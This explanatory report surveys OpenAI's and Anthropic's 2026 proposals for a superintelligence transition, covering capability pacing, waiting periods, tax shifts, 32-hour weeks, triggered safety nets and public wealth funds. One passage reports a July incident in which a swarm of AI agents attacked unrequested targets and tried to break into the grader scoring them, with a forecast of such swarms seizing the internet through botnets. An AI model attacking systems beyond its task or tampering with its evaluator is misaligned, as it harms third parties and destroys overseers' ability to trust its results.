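# Policy proposals for a transition to superintelligence that keep people first: what they demand and how they could be enforced

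## What do AI developers mean by superintelligence, and what have they proposed for its arrival?

Superintelligence usually means AI systems that would outperform the smartest humans. Since 2023, and far more often in 2026, companies trying to build such systems have published proposals for managing their arrival. The proposals cover who should receive the gains, what say workers and the public should have, and which safety conditions a developer should meet before it makes its models more capable. The central texts come from two American rivals, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Both are frontier developers, meaning they train the most capable models.

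### What the word means

OpenAI's definition has changed. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever described superintelligence as "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI". OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from the same year, describes AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". The 2023 definition of superintelligence therefore relies on a comparison with AGI, which is itself defined by comparison with humans, and it depends mostly on how "dramatically" is interpreted. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations of the day.

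In April 2026 OpenAI described superintelligence as AI "capable of outperforming the smartest humans even when AI assists them", as quoted in The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*. By this definition, a system would have to beat a first-rate mathematician who has an AI model to help her, which is harder than beating her when she works alone. OpenAI's sentence doesn't specify which model the human would use. An older model would make the test demanding but ordinary, but if the human uses the system being tested, the definition requires that she add nothing to the pair, or even hold it back. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, paraphrased the definition without the clause about assistance.

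OpenAI also claimed that the transition had already begun, because its best systems had progressed from tasks that take people minutes to tasks that take hours, and projects that take months would come next. This is decent evidence of a trend, but weaker evidence that AI will surpass the smartest humans, since a long task can still be easy for an expert.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, mostly uses another term. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wrote of "powerful AI", or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and thought it likely to arrive if the scaling laws held for only a year or two more. (Scaling laws are the observed regularities by which models become more capable as developers spend more computing power on them.)

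None of these phrases could be used in a statute as written, because they don't specify the tasks, the group of humans to compare against or the margin of superiority. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) came somewhat closer to a measurement by proposing limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". But those limits could change as safeguards improve and as human capabilities grow, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

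### What "people first" covers

The phrase comes from OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the page that announced a short policy paper of the same name. OpenAI presented the ideas there as ways to expand opportunity, share prosperity and build resilient institutions. The paper is a long list of quite different kinds of ideas.

Some proposals concern money and working time, such as a publicly owned investment fund for all citizens, new taxes on capital and trials of a four-day week. Others concern danger and, according to The Decoder, include audits for the few most advanced models, a channel for companies to report accidents and near misses, and "model-containment playbooks", which are plans for coordinated action once a dangerous system is already loose. Much of the paper is about access to AI and people's say in how it is used. OpenAI compared access to AI with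 mass literacy campaigns and rural electrification, and wanted free or low-cost options for everybody. Employees would get a formal role in deciding where their workplace uses AI, and the public a structured way to comment on how models should behave. OpenAI also warned that the gains could concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI".

OpenAI called the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and invited others to refine or challenge them. It offered research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using its models, and by 9 June it had received more than 400 responses. Goldman reported that critics called the whole exercise a cover for "regulatory nihilism". The charge has some merit, because OpenAI proposed a fund for every citizen but left policymakers and AI companies to decide later who would pay into it. But OpenAI's later support for regulation counts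 against the charge. In its public policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) backed safety laws in California, New York and Illinois that include enforceable accountability for developers.

### The main documents in order

- 22 May 2023: OpenAI's three leaders called for coordination among the main developers, possibly with a cap on how fast AI capability may grow each year, and for an international authority to inspect the largest projects.
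- 6 April 2026: OpenAI released its people-first paper, which it addressed mostly to the United States.
- 8 June 2026: Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, rejected the automation of everything as a goal, gave people the long-term role of deciding what is worth doing, and supported an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary.
- June 2026: Amodei argued that rules requiring developers to disclose their safety tests no longer sufficed, and that government should be able to block dangerous models much as the US aviation regulator can ground unsafe aircraft.
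- 12 September 2026: Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed slowing the growth of AI capability in three steps, from outside evaluators inside each company to coordination among democracies and then worldwide.
- 30 November 2026: OpenAI proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems.
- 30 November 2026: Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law on frontier AI, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic was delaying its own next training run.

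Altman and Brockman signed both the 2023 text and OpenAI's essay of 30 November 2026, and both include the idea of holding capability to an agreed limit, but their attitude to not building superintelligence at all changed. In 2023 they thought it "unintuitively risky and difficult to stop the creation of superintelligence", because costs were falling, the number of builders was rising, and a halt would take something like a global surveillance regime that might fail anyway. In November 2026 they wrote that they would rather never build it than build it in a way that gives up human control. The two positions are compatible, since a company may decline to build superintelligence while expecting others to go ahead. But if the 2023 reasoning still holds, OpenAI's refusal alone would not prevent superintelligence, and much depends on whether the other developers make the same commitment, as Altman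 and Brockman asked them to.

Amodei's position changed more, and faster. In June he still warned that measures stricter than testing, auditing and the power to block a release would get ahead of the evidence. By September he wanted the whole industry to slow down. He had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a capable system might deceive or misbehave. He believes researchers can learn a great deal from the models of 2026, so extra time would now be useful.

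### Why the demands hardened in 2026

Amodei gave two reasons for his change of mind. The first was a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. A swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their assignment. They also tried to break into the "grader" that evaluated their performance. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei worried about a stronger model behaving the same way. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is only a forecast, and it comes from the head of a competing company, but he also acknowledged similar, milder incidents at Anthropic. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* brought up the attack too, while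 discussing risks that do not start with malicious humans. Amodei's second reason was that AI had begun to speed up AI research. Developers call this recursive self-improvement when AI systems help to build more capable successors. In June Altman and Pachocki had expected most of this to come later, and believed that AI systems might do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. By September Amodei described self-improvement as starting across the industry, and said it was the main cause of a drastic acceleration since roughly the summer. These are developers' accounts of their own laboratories, which helps to explain why he put outside evaluators first among his three steps.

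### How the other large developers responded

Altman agreed with Amodei within days and promised to admit independent evaluators to OpenAI as well. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that he named two outcomes to avoid: humanity losing control of the future to AI, and one company or country using AI to gain extraordinary power over everyone else. Developers' earlier safety frameworks dealt mainly with the deployment of finished models, and he thought attention should now move to the period when models are still being trained and tested. He said OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that a step is safe, before any large round of reinforcement learning (training by reward) that it expects to make a model much more capable.

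Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, which has described its own aim as "humanist superintelligence", welcomed "deliberate pacing" in a post. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support for Amodei's proposal. Such support commits a company to little, because its chief executive can favour pacing in general without naming a model the company would hold back or a level of ability at which it would stop to check.

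Elon Musk of xAI endorsed Amodei's call. However, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research itself was unlikely to slow and suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would protect people from misuse of a released product, but it would not address the two things that had alarmed Amodei, which were a model misbehaving inside the company and a company already using a model to build its successor.

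### Promises and binding rules

Nearly all of these texts mix what a company says it will do with what it wants a government to require. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no outside body can force the company to keep. A binding rule needs a duty precise enough that people can tell when someone has broken it, a way to detect breaches, a consequence for them, and someone with the authority to impose it.

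For example, Amodei wants one of Anthropic's measures of 30 November, a 14-day waiting period, in both forms. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is trying it out on itself. For 14 days after the company finishes training a model that raises the state of the art, it will not use that model for research meant to make the next generation more capable. It may still use the model for safety and security work during that time, once it has confirmed that internal use is safe. The wait gives human researchers time to study the new model before the company uses it to help build another.

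This duty is fairly precise. But suppose a competitor released a better model on the fifth day and Anthropic's managers immediately put their own new model to work. An outside evaluator with access to the company's systems might notice, but no official could order the managers to stop, and the company would face no penalty beyond any public embarrassment.

Amodei asks legislators for a wait of about 60 to 90 days, which the responsible agency could extend. To make the wait binding, a legislature would have to define when training is finished and how large an improvement brings a model under the rule. It would also have to let inspectors see what the company's computers are doing, set a penalty for early use, and name the agency that may impose it. The proposed wait is four to six times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted for itself. Competition probably explains much of the gap, since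 a company that waits alone loses ground to those that do not. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and Anews reports that it cited the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards.

Companies can make promises faster than legislatures can pass laws. Altman did not want companies to wait for legislation to start earning public confidence, and Amodei noted in June that Congress can take several years to act. There is also a risk of binding companies to the wrong requirements. Amodei wrote that if a company fixes a rigid list of safety requirements for future models, it may well spend 95% of its compliance effort on items that turn out to matter very little, while the list omits some of the largest dangers. He added that Anthropic had run into this problem several times with its own voluntary frameworks, which are much easier to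 change than legislation.

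## How would workers and taxpayers share in the gains?

OpenAI's April 2026 paper contains 20 ideas, nine of them about safety and oversight. *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, the company's summary, lists the other eleven under the heading "Building an Open Economy". These include new taxes, a shorter working week, help for people who start AI-based businesses, faster construction of power grids and direct support for caregivers. According to Quartz's *OpenAI's policy roadmap proposes ways to share AI wealth and support workers*, many of the ideas had circulated in Washington for years, mostly among progressive lawmakers, but public support from a leading AI developer was new.

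### Moving taxes from wages to capital

Taxes on wages fund much of the American safety net. When a company replaces a worker with software, she stops paying these taxes at about the time she starts to need help. OpenAI expects AI to shift income from wages to corporate profits and capital gains (increases in the value of assets such as shares). It warned that this would erode the revenue behind Social Security, Medicaid and food assistance (Fortune, 2026).

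The problem exists even if the economy as a whole does well. Anthropic (2026), in its *Economic Policy Framework* of June, pointed out that effective tax rates on labour are substantially higher than those on capital. Suppose a country earns 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners of capital 40, and the government taxes wages at 25% and capital income at 15%. It collects 21. If the shares reverse, the same rates bring in 19, and the economy has to grow by more than a tenth before revenue is back where it started. (These rates are invented, but any gap in the same direction has the same effect.)

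OpenAI suggested higher taxes on the largest capital gains, on corporate income, or on what it called "sustained AI-driven returns", and wanted governments to explore taxes on automated labour. It didn't choose among them. ITEP, an American tax-policy institute, notes that US law doesn't count a capital gain as income until the owner sells the asset. A founder whose shares rise by $10 billion therefore owes no tax on the increase until he sells, and a higher rate gives him another reason not to sell. A corporate income tax may raise little for years from a developer that spends its revenue on data centres, because the developer may report little taxable profit. A tax on AI-driven returns would require somebody to decide how much of a bank's profit came from AI and how much came from other causes, such as higher interest rates.

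The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla offered a more specific plan at about the same time. According to Fortune, he estimated that people earning over $10 million a year pay 40% of all capital gains taxes, and concluded from this that the overall tax burden need not rise. Economists can check that claim, but they have little to check in OpenAI's list, which names no tax rate or timeline.

A tax on automated labour also needs a unit to measure what is taxed. An inspector can count robots, but there is no obvious unit to count when a language model drafts letters. Anthropic mentions tokens (the fragments of words that a model processes), computing power and revenue as possible measures. Under a tax per token, a hospital that uses AI to help its nurses would pay the same rate as a company that uses it to replace its clerks.

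Economists have found a case for taxing automation, though mostly a temporary one. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles modelled an economy in which older routine workers can no longer change occupation. In their model, a robot tax is worthwhile while those workers remain in the labour force, and the best rate falls to zero once they retire. Beraja and Zorzi, whose *Inefficient Automation* Anthropic cites, argue that displaced workers need time to find new work and can't borrow enough to live on meanwhile, and that firms ignore this hardship when they decide how fast to automate. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at roughly 25 to 34% but equipment and software at only about 5% after the 2017 tax reform. In their model, replacing the 2010s tax rates on both with the optimal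 ones would raise employment by about 4%.

These results all come from models fitted to earlier kinds of automation, so the numbers should be applied to AI only with great caution. They also show a tension in OpenAI's proposal, because a temporary tax can slow displacement, but financing pensions after wages have shrunk requires a permanent one. If the temporary tax works, it raises little money. That is fine as long as the workers who kept their jobs continue to pay tax on their wages, but if they lose those jobs anyway, the tax is a poor way to fund Social Security.

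OpenAI would pair the new taxes with wage-linked incentives, modelled on existing research tax credits, for firms that retain, retrain and invest in their workers. But a firm can collect such a credit for people it never meant to dismiss. Anthropic proposes a similar multi-year tax credit for companies that move workers into substantially different roles when they adopt AI. It cites evidence that such credits can preserve employment during shocks but can also prop up unproductive firms and attract fraud.

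### Efficiency dividends and the 32-hour week

OpenAI uses "efficiency dividend" to mean a worker's share of what her employer saves through AI. The employer might provide it as a larger retirement contribution, better health cover, a bonus or free time. The most specific version is a trial of a 32-hour or four-day week with "no loss in pay", as quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI proposes a four-day work week to share AI productivity gains*. Output and service levels would have to stay constant during the trial. The firm would then turn the saved hours into a permanently shorter week, paid time off that workers can bank, or both.

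Cutting a 40-hour week to 32 hours without reducing output requires workers to produce 25% more per hour. Employers have tried shorter weeks, mostly without AI. Under the usual model, which the World Economic Forum (2025) calls 100:80:100, workers receive full pay for 80% of the time in return for full output. An early trial in Ireland involved roughly 20 companies, according to McKinsey's *Author Talks*, and larger trials followed in North America, Britain and Australia.

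In the British trial of 2022, 61 companies with about 2,900 workers cut hours for six months, and 56 kept the shorter week when the trial ended. Revenue rose by about 1.4% on average among the minority of companies that supplied usable figures. Fan, Schor and colleagues (2025), in *Work time reduction via a 4-day workweek finds improvements in workers' well-being*, compared 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six countries with staff at 12 companies that had not cut their hours. The employees with shorter weeks reported less burnout, better mental health and greater job satisfaction.

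The trials provide fairly good evidence that participants felt better, but much weaker evidence about output, which OpenAI wants to hold constant. The companies volunteered, so they probably expected a shorter week to suit them. Workers reported their own well-being and knew a good result might win them a permanent day off. SAP's *The future of work may be just four days long* describes Schor as lead researcher at 4 Day Week Global, a nonprofit that helps organisations run such pilots. This doesn't invalidate the findings, but replication by people with no connection to the campaign would be very valuable.

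A more basic limitation of the trials as a guide to an economy full of AI is that the companies agreed to keep their staff. A firm whose workers become 25% more productive can give them all a day off each week or dismiss one in five, and produce as much as before either way. It can also keep everyone at 40 hours and sell more. The employers in the trials had already chosen the day off, so the results don't show how often employers in general would choose it. That will depend on how easily workers can find other jobs, how much say they have in the decision, and whether competitors are cutting costs.

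Axios' *The four-day workweek gets a new booster* (2025) reported on a startup whose chief executive had moved to 32 hours at unchanged pay because of AI. Fortune (2023) reported a projection by Autonomy, a British think tank, that within ten years 8.8 million people in Britain could have a 32-hour week without losing pay. But one of Autonomy's two scenarios assumed that AI would cut working hours by 20%, which is the same as a reduction from 40 hours to 32. The projection shows how many people might benefit if the gains arrived and employers passed them on, but it gives little evidence of how likely either is.

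### Portable benefits and the right to AI

Many Americans get health insurance and a pension through their employer, so losing a job can mean losing both. OpenAI wants healthcare, retirement savings and training support to follow the worker from job to job. This would help people who lose their jobs to AI and people who stay in bad jobs for the insurance. The proposal doesn't specify who would pay when a person has three part-time employers, or none. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes a grant the company gave the Progressive Policy Institute in August to work out the legal and technical changes.

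OpenAI wants people to have free or cheap access to AI, which it calls the "right to AI". The company had argued for this before the April paper, in Semafor's *To get AI right, it should be a right*. The right would give everybody a baseline of useful AI, but not "unmediated access to the most advanced frontier systems". There are safety reasons for that restriction, but it could also leave the right worth very little, because OpenAI didn't define the baseline. If the best models make a lawyer five times as productive while the free ones write passable letters, a country could honour the right in full and still see most of the gains go to people who pay for more. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the right, since a government that guarantees access to AI has to buy it from somebody.

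OpenAI set no tests of success for these measures. The last column below gives the plainest tests that its wording allows.

| Measure | Who must act | Instrument | Rate, threshold or date named | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of the tax base | Congress | Tax law | None | Wage-tax revenue falls and nothing replaces it |
| Wage-linked incentives | Congress | Tax credit | None | Firms claim the credit for staff they would have kept anyway |
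| Efficiency dividends | Employers | Company policy or agreement with a union | None | Costs fall while pay, benefits and hours stay the same |
| 32-hour pilots | Employers and unions, with an incentive | Time-limited trial | 32 hours at full pay; no start date or number of pilots | Firms return to 40 hours when the trial ends |
| Portable benefits | Congress, states and benefit providers | Benefits law and shared accounts | None | A worker who changes jobs still loses her cover |
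| Right to AI | Governments and AI companies | Free or cheap access, with training | None | People still go without because of cost |
| Adaptive safety net | Congress, states and statistical agencies | Benefits that expand automatically | Thresholds proposed but not set | Workers lose their jobs and extra support never starts |

### How the adaptive safety net would work

The last of these measures is the most mechanical, and would come closest to a binding rule if a legislature set the numbers. OpenAI first wants existing programmes such as unemployment insurance, food assistance, Social Security, Medicaid and Medicare to be "fully functional, accessible, and responsive" (quoted in Reason, 2026). Government would then measure in real time how AI affects jobs, wages and job quality, using metrics that include unemployment and "indicators of regional or industry-specific displacement" (quoted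 in Research Live, *OpenAI encourages employers to convert AI efficiency gains into employee benefits*).

Lawmakers would also agree in advance on a package of extra help that starts without a new vote when the metric crosses a set threshold. The package could include cash, training and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. The help is temporary, so the law also needs a rule for when it ends.

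A hypothetical state has a million people in its labour force, 50,000 of them unemployed, a rate of 5%. It has 60,000 customer-service workers, and in one year AI eliminates 20,000 of their jobs. Of the people who lose those jobs, 8,000 soon find other work at lower pay, 6,000 look for work without success, and 6,000 give up looking. People who have stopped looking don't count as unemployed or as part of the labour force, so the state now has 56,000 unemployed in a labour force of 994,000.

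| Metric | Threshold | Reading after the shock | Does support start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State unemployment rate | 6.5% | 5.6% | No |
| State unemployment rate | 5.5% | 5.6% | Yes |
| Fall in total employment over a year | 2% | 1.3% | No |
| Fall in jobs in one occupation over a year | 15% | 33% | Yes |

The same event starts the programme under only two of these four rules. A finance ministry worried about cost would have good reason to choose 6.5%, while a labour ministry might choose 5.5%. OpenAI didn't say who would choose. *Policy Analysis*, an individual's online commentary on the paper, objects that whoever controls the data could keep the safety net from ever activating. Congress could reduce that danger by writing the threshold into law and leaving the measurement to an independent statistical agency, but Congress would then have trouble replacing the metric if it proved to be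 the wrong one.

A trigger based on layoffs may well be the wrong one. In its own work on jobs, OpenAI found that unemployment since early 2024 had risen more in some occupations with little exposure to AI than in those it considers most at risk. It added that the effects of AI may appear first in hiring, wages or entry-level openings. A layoff trigger would miss graduates who never get a first job.

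The rule for stopping support can also fail. Suppose the invented state set the threshold at 5.5% unemployment and support began. If another 10,000 unemployed people then stopped looking for work, the unemployment rate would fall to 4.7% and support would end, although nobody had found a job.

If the trigger is specific to AI, somebody has to establish that AI caused a layoff, and the employer, who knows the most about it, may have reasons to blame the economy instead. The United States has used this kind of rule in Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for workers who lost their jobs because of imports. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* welcomed OpenAI's safety net but thought that help for "industry-specific displacement" risked repeating that programme's restrictive eligibility rules. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market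 fixes for AI* would rather repair ordinary unemployment insurance, which helps people whatever cost them their jobs. This seems right for the basic payment, since people have to pay rent however they lost their jobs. The cause matters more for retraining, because it helps to know whether the old occupation is coming back.

### The trigger that already exists

American unemployment insurance has had an automatic trigger for over fifty years. The Federal-State Extended Unemployment Compensation Act of 1970 added up to 13 weeks of benefits in states with high unemployment. Under its standard test, the extra weeks begin when the insured unemployment rate, the share of covered workers drawing regular benefits, averages at least 5% over 13 weeks. That average must also be at least 120% of the average for the same weeks in the previous two years. States may add a test based on total unemployment,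 with a threshold of 6.5%. The invented state above would fail this second test.

The existing law has the parts OpenAI left blank: a metric, a number, a period and a rule for ending. But its record is mixed. Anthropic writes that the triggers "can fire late and unevenly", and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions on top of them.

The comparison with previous years is a particular problem if AI displaces people permanently. If a state's insured rate jumped from 3% to 5.5% and stayed there, it would be 183% of the earlier average in the first year and 129% in the second, so benefits would continue. In the third year it would be 100% of the average, and the extra weeks would stop even though just as many people were out of work. Congress wrote the test for recessions, which are temporary, so a safety net for AI would need a test that still works if the jobs don't return.

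### Anthropic's tiers

Anthropic began in October 2025 with a loose collection of ideas, none of which it endorsed at the time. According to Eastgate Software, a technology vendor that summarised them, they included adjustment assistance for displaced workers and taxes on computing power or tokens for moderate disruption, and value-added taxes and national wealth funds for a rapid transformation. The June 2026 framework ties each set of policies to an unemployment rate and endorses them much more firmly, at least for the milder scenarios.

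If unemployment is about 5% and workers are changing jobs faster than usual, Anthropic recommends investment accounts for every American, wage insurance, retention credits, simpler occupational licensing and training linked to particular employers. At about 10%, it would extend unemployment insurance automatically, using the same trigger in every state, and make monthly payments to people who have exhausted their benefits or searched unsuccessfully for a first job. If unemployment rises above "historical peaks", it expects government to replace the income of a large share of the workforce. Benefits would then move towards a common floor, because it becomes hard to justify basing them on wages people earned years ago.

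Anthropic also reports evidence against its own suggestions, while OpenAI's summary of its ideas includes no such evidence. For example, wage insurance appears to pay for itself in American data by reducing unemployment payments and raising income tax revenue, but Anthropic calls the results from Canada and Germany "less encouraging".

The tiers are imprecise. Anthropic doesn't say how long unemployment must stay at 10%, and "historical peaks" could mean just under 15%, the highest monthly rate in the modern official series, or the roughly 25% that historians estimate for the Depression. It is also unclear what should happen between the lower two tiers, at 7.5% for example. They are five percentage points apart, or more than 8 million people in a labour force of about 170 million.

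Anthropic's second tier also includes support for regulations and incentives that make firms displace workers more slowly, provided that they apply to every firm. OpenAI's economic ideas include no equivalent. Anthropic would support these measures at around 10% unemployment. In May 2025 Amodei warned of unemployment between 10% and 20% within one to five years, and even the low end of that forecast would reach the threshold, although Fortune (2026) notes that his framing has shifted considerably since. For the highest tier, Anthropic is as tentative as OpenAI. It lists higher capital gains taxes, consumption taxes, levies on AI use and basic income, but says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies". It says it is willing to pay its "fair share", without specifying how much that would be.

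### Who makes the hard choices

The most common complaint about OpenAI's paper is that it leaves the difficult decisions to other people. It is easier to agree that taxes should be fair than to agree on a rate. Salvaggio, in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial* (2026), saw the paper partly as OpenAI's attempt to present itself as a responsible steward while it faced competitive pressure and a future stock-market listing. *Reason* objected from the other side of the debate that expanding the existing safety net would repeat mechanisms that had already failed.

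OpenAI replies that the ideas are early and that people should "choose among" them "through the democratic process". This reply has some merit, because if an AI company had presented a finished tax bill, many of the same critics would rightly have accused it of writing its own rules.

In August, OpenAI awarded other organisations the research grants it had promised in April, a total of $1 million for 14 projects that are meant to fill some of the gaps. The Tax Foundation will compare ways of taxing an economy with less labour income. A joint commission of the American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute will connect indicators of disruption to policy responses, which is the missing part of the adaptive safety net. The Progressive Policy Institute will prototype "livelihood insurance" that pays out when a whole occupation changes. The projects run for six months, and their results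 are due in 2027. The grants average about $71,000 in cash per project, whereas Anthropic announced an initial $200 million in June for research on AI's effects on jobs and the economy, as Fortune (2026) reported.

The appeal to democracy makes sense for tax rates and benefit thresholds, which no company should set, but it doesn't apply to measures that need no legislation. OpenAI could trial a 32-hour week with its own staff and publish the results. It could also say what tax rate it would support on its own "sustained AI-driven returns". Congress would still decide, but the debate would have a number to start from.

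## Could a public wealth fund give every citizen a stake?

OpenAI has reportedly considered giving between 1% and 5% of its shares to its proposed public wealth fund, an investment fund for all citizens, but it has discussed the figure only in private talks with the White House. At the valuation OpenAI was seeking in September 2026, a 5% gift would pay each American about $8 a year. Payments large enough to live on would require a much bigger share of the industry, extraordinary growth, or both.

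### How the fund would work

Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* says that those who "own the robots" win when income shifts towards capital. A public wealth fund would make everybody a part-owner, whereas a tax takes some of the owners' income each year.

OpenAI's April paper describes the fund in a short passage quoted by Thubron (2026) in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*. Once policymakers and AI companies had agreed how to seed it, the fund could make diversified, long-term investments in AI developers and in firms that use AI. Citizens would have a stake whether or not they had savings to invest. The passage doesn't specify the fund's size or payout rate.

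These gaps matter because some of the choices conflict. Companies that spend heavily on growth often pay no dividend, so a fund full of AI shares would have to sell some every year to pay citizens, or make them wait for their money. If the fund sold most of its AI shares and bought shares across the whole economy, payments would be steadier, but the public would lose most of its stake in AI and any votes that came with the shares.

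### The talks about OpenAI's shares

Altman first proposed donating equity to the Trump administration in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable. Trump confirmed in June 2026 that talks were under way, and the Financial Times reported the figures soon afterwards. The Free Press Journal, citing that report, described a gift of a 1% to 5% stake that would use no taxpayer money, with terms not yet final. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* valued a 5% stake at $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. Altman wanted every leading American AI developer to give the same percentage.

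The other developers had made no such promise. Thubron writes that Anthropic was reportedly not involved in the talks, and SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* adds that creating the fund would probably take an act of Congress. The administration hadn't decided how to use the shares. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supported a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put the equity into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. A later Congress would find it harder to take back money in a child's account than to cancel an annual payment, but such an account does little for an adult who has just lost her job.

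The clearest change since July is in OpenAI's valuation. Bloomberg reported in September that the company was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If investors agree, the same 5% stake will be worth about $70 billion, 64% more than in March, even though OpenAI isn't offering a larger share.

### What each person would receive

The table below shows each stake divided among 340 million people, roughly the US population, assuming the fund pays out 4% of its value each year, a rate many endowments consider sustainable. The first three rows use the $1.4 trillion valuation. The fourth uses an estimate in The Fulcrum of the combined value of 5% stakes in OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta, and the last uses Senator Bernie Sanders's estimate for the much larger fund he proposes.

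| Stake | Value of the fund | Value per person | Yearly payout per person at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of OpenAI | $14 billion | $41 | $1.65 |
| 5% of OpenAI | $70 billion | $206 | $8.24 |
| 50% of OpenAI | $700 billion | $2,059 | $82 |
| 5% of six large AI companies | $800 billion | $2,353 | $94 |
| 50% of every company in Sanders's bill | $7 trillion | $20,588 | $824 |

A 5% stake in six companies would pay slightly more than a 50% stake in OpenAI alone. The size of the cheque therefore depends more on whether competitors match OpenAI's gift, which is Altman's condition, than on whether OpenAI gives 1% or 5%.

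Growth would help, but paying everybody $1,000 a year would take a fund of $8.5 trillion, assuming it pays out 4% a year. A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth that much only if the company were worth $170 trillion, about 121 times the September figure and more than the world economy produces in a year. The six-company fund would have to grow between ten and eleven times, which would take about 25 years at 10% a year after payouts. That is possible, but it would be too late to help a worker who loses her job in 2028.

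### Sanders's alternative: half of every large AI company

In June 2026 Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would make large AI companies issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury owned 50% of each. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, so an investor's 10% stake would shrink to 5%. If the company later gave a million new shares to its employees, it would owe the Treasury another million. OpenAI's gift would need a similar rule to stay at 5%. Without one, issuing $30 billion of new shares at the September valuation would reduce it to about 4.9%.

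The bill covers companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or large AI models. A company that also has other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business within 90 days, and the public would get half of only the AI business.

Sanders's Senate office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual dividend could pay everyone more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or $1,029 per person. The $7 trillion is harder to check. It implies that the AI businesses are worth $14 trillion, but Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit* values Alphabet, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI at about $7.7 trillion together. Chipmakers and data-centre owners could account for the rest, but much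 of the value of Alphabet and Meta comes from advertising, which the bill would probably split off.

Raising cash for the payouts is also a problem. The bill authorises Congress to take 5% of the fund's value each year, but no payout may require the fund to sell shares. Alphabet and Meta pay dividends of well under 1% of their share price. If dividends were to cover the whole payout, the companies would need to distribute about $700 billion a year on Sanders's figures, because private owners would receive as much as the fund. If dividends fell short, the commission that runs the fund could make up the difference only by choosing to sell shares, and the public would gradually lose the control that the bill is meant to give it.

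That control is the bill's other purpose. The president would choose seven commissioners from lists supplied by congressional leaders, subject to Senate confirmation. The commissioners would vote the shares and appoint directors. With exactly half the votes, they could block a decision but couldn't pass one if every other shareholder opposed them.

Roll Call (2026) judged in June that the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. In mid-August, BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) still listed Sanders as the only sponsor and showed no action since the day he introduced it, when the Senate referred it to the Finance Committee. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it by then.

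### What Alaska and Norway did with oil

Altman and Sanders both cite Alaska. In 1976 Alaskans amended their constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's royalties and certain other income from oil and minerals into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state may only invest the principal, and changing that rule requires a two-thirds vote in both legislative chambers and then a popular vote. A later law lets the legislature draw 5% of the fund's five-year average value, which pays for public services and a yearly dividend to residents.

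Alaska's dividend has much weaker protection than its fund's principal. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the dividend depends on the ordinary budget, despite an older formula in state law. According to the findings in Sanders's bill, each resident received $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. Sanders's fund would have the same weakness, because Congress would have to appropriate the money each year and could spend it on housing or health care instead of cheques. Its principal would be less safe than Alaska's, since an ordinary act of Congress could repeal the whole arrangement.

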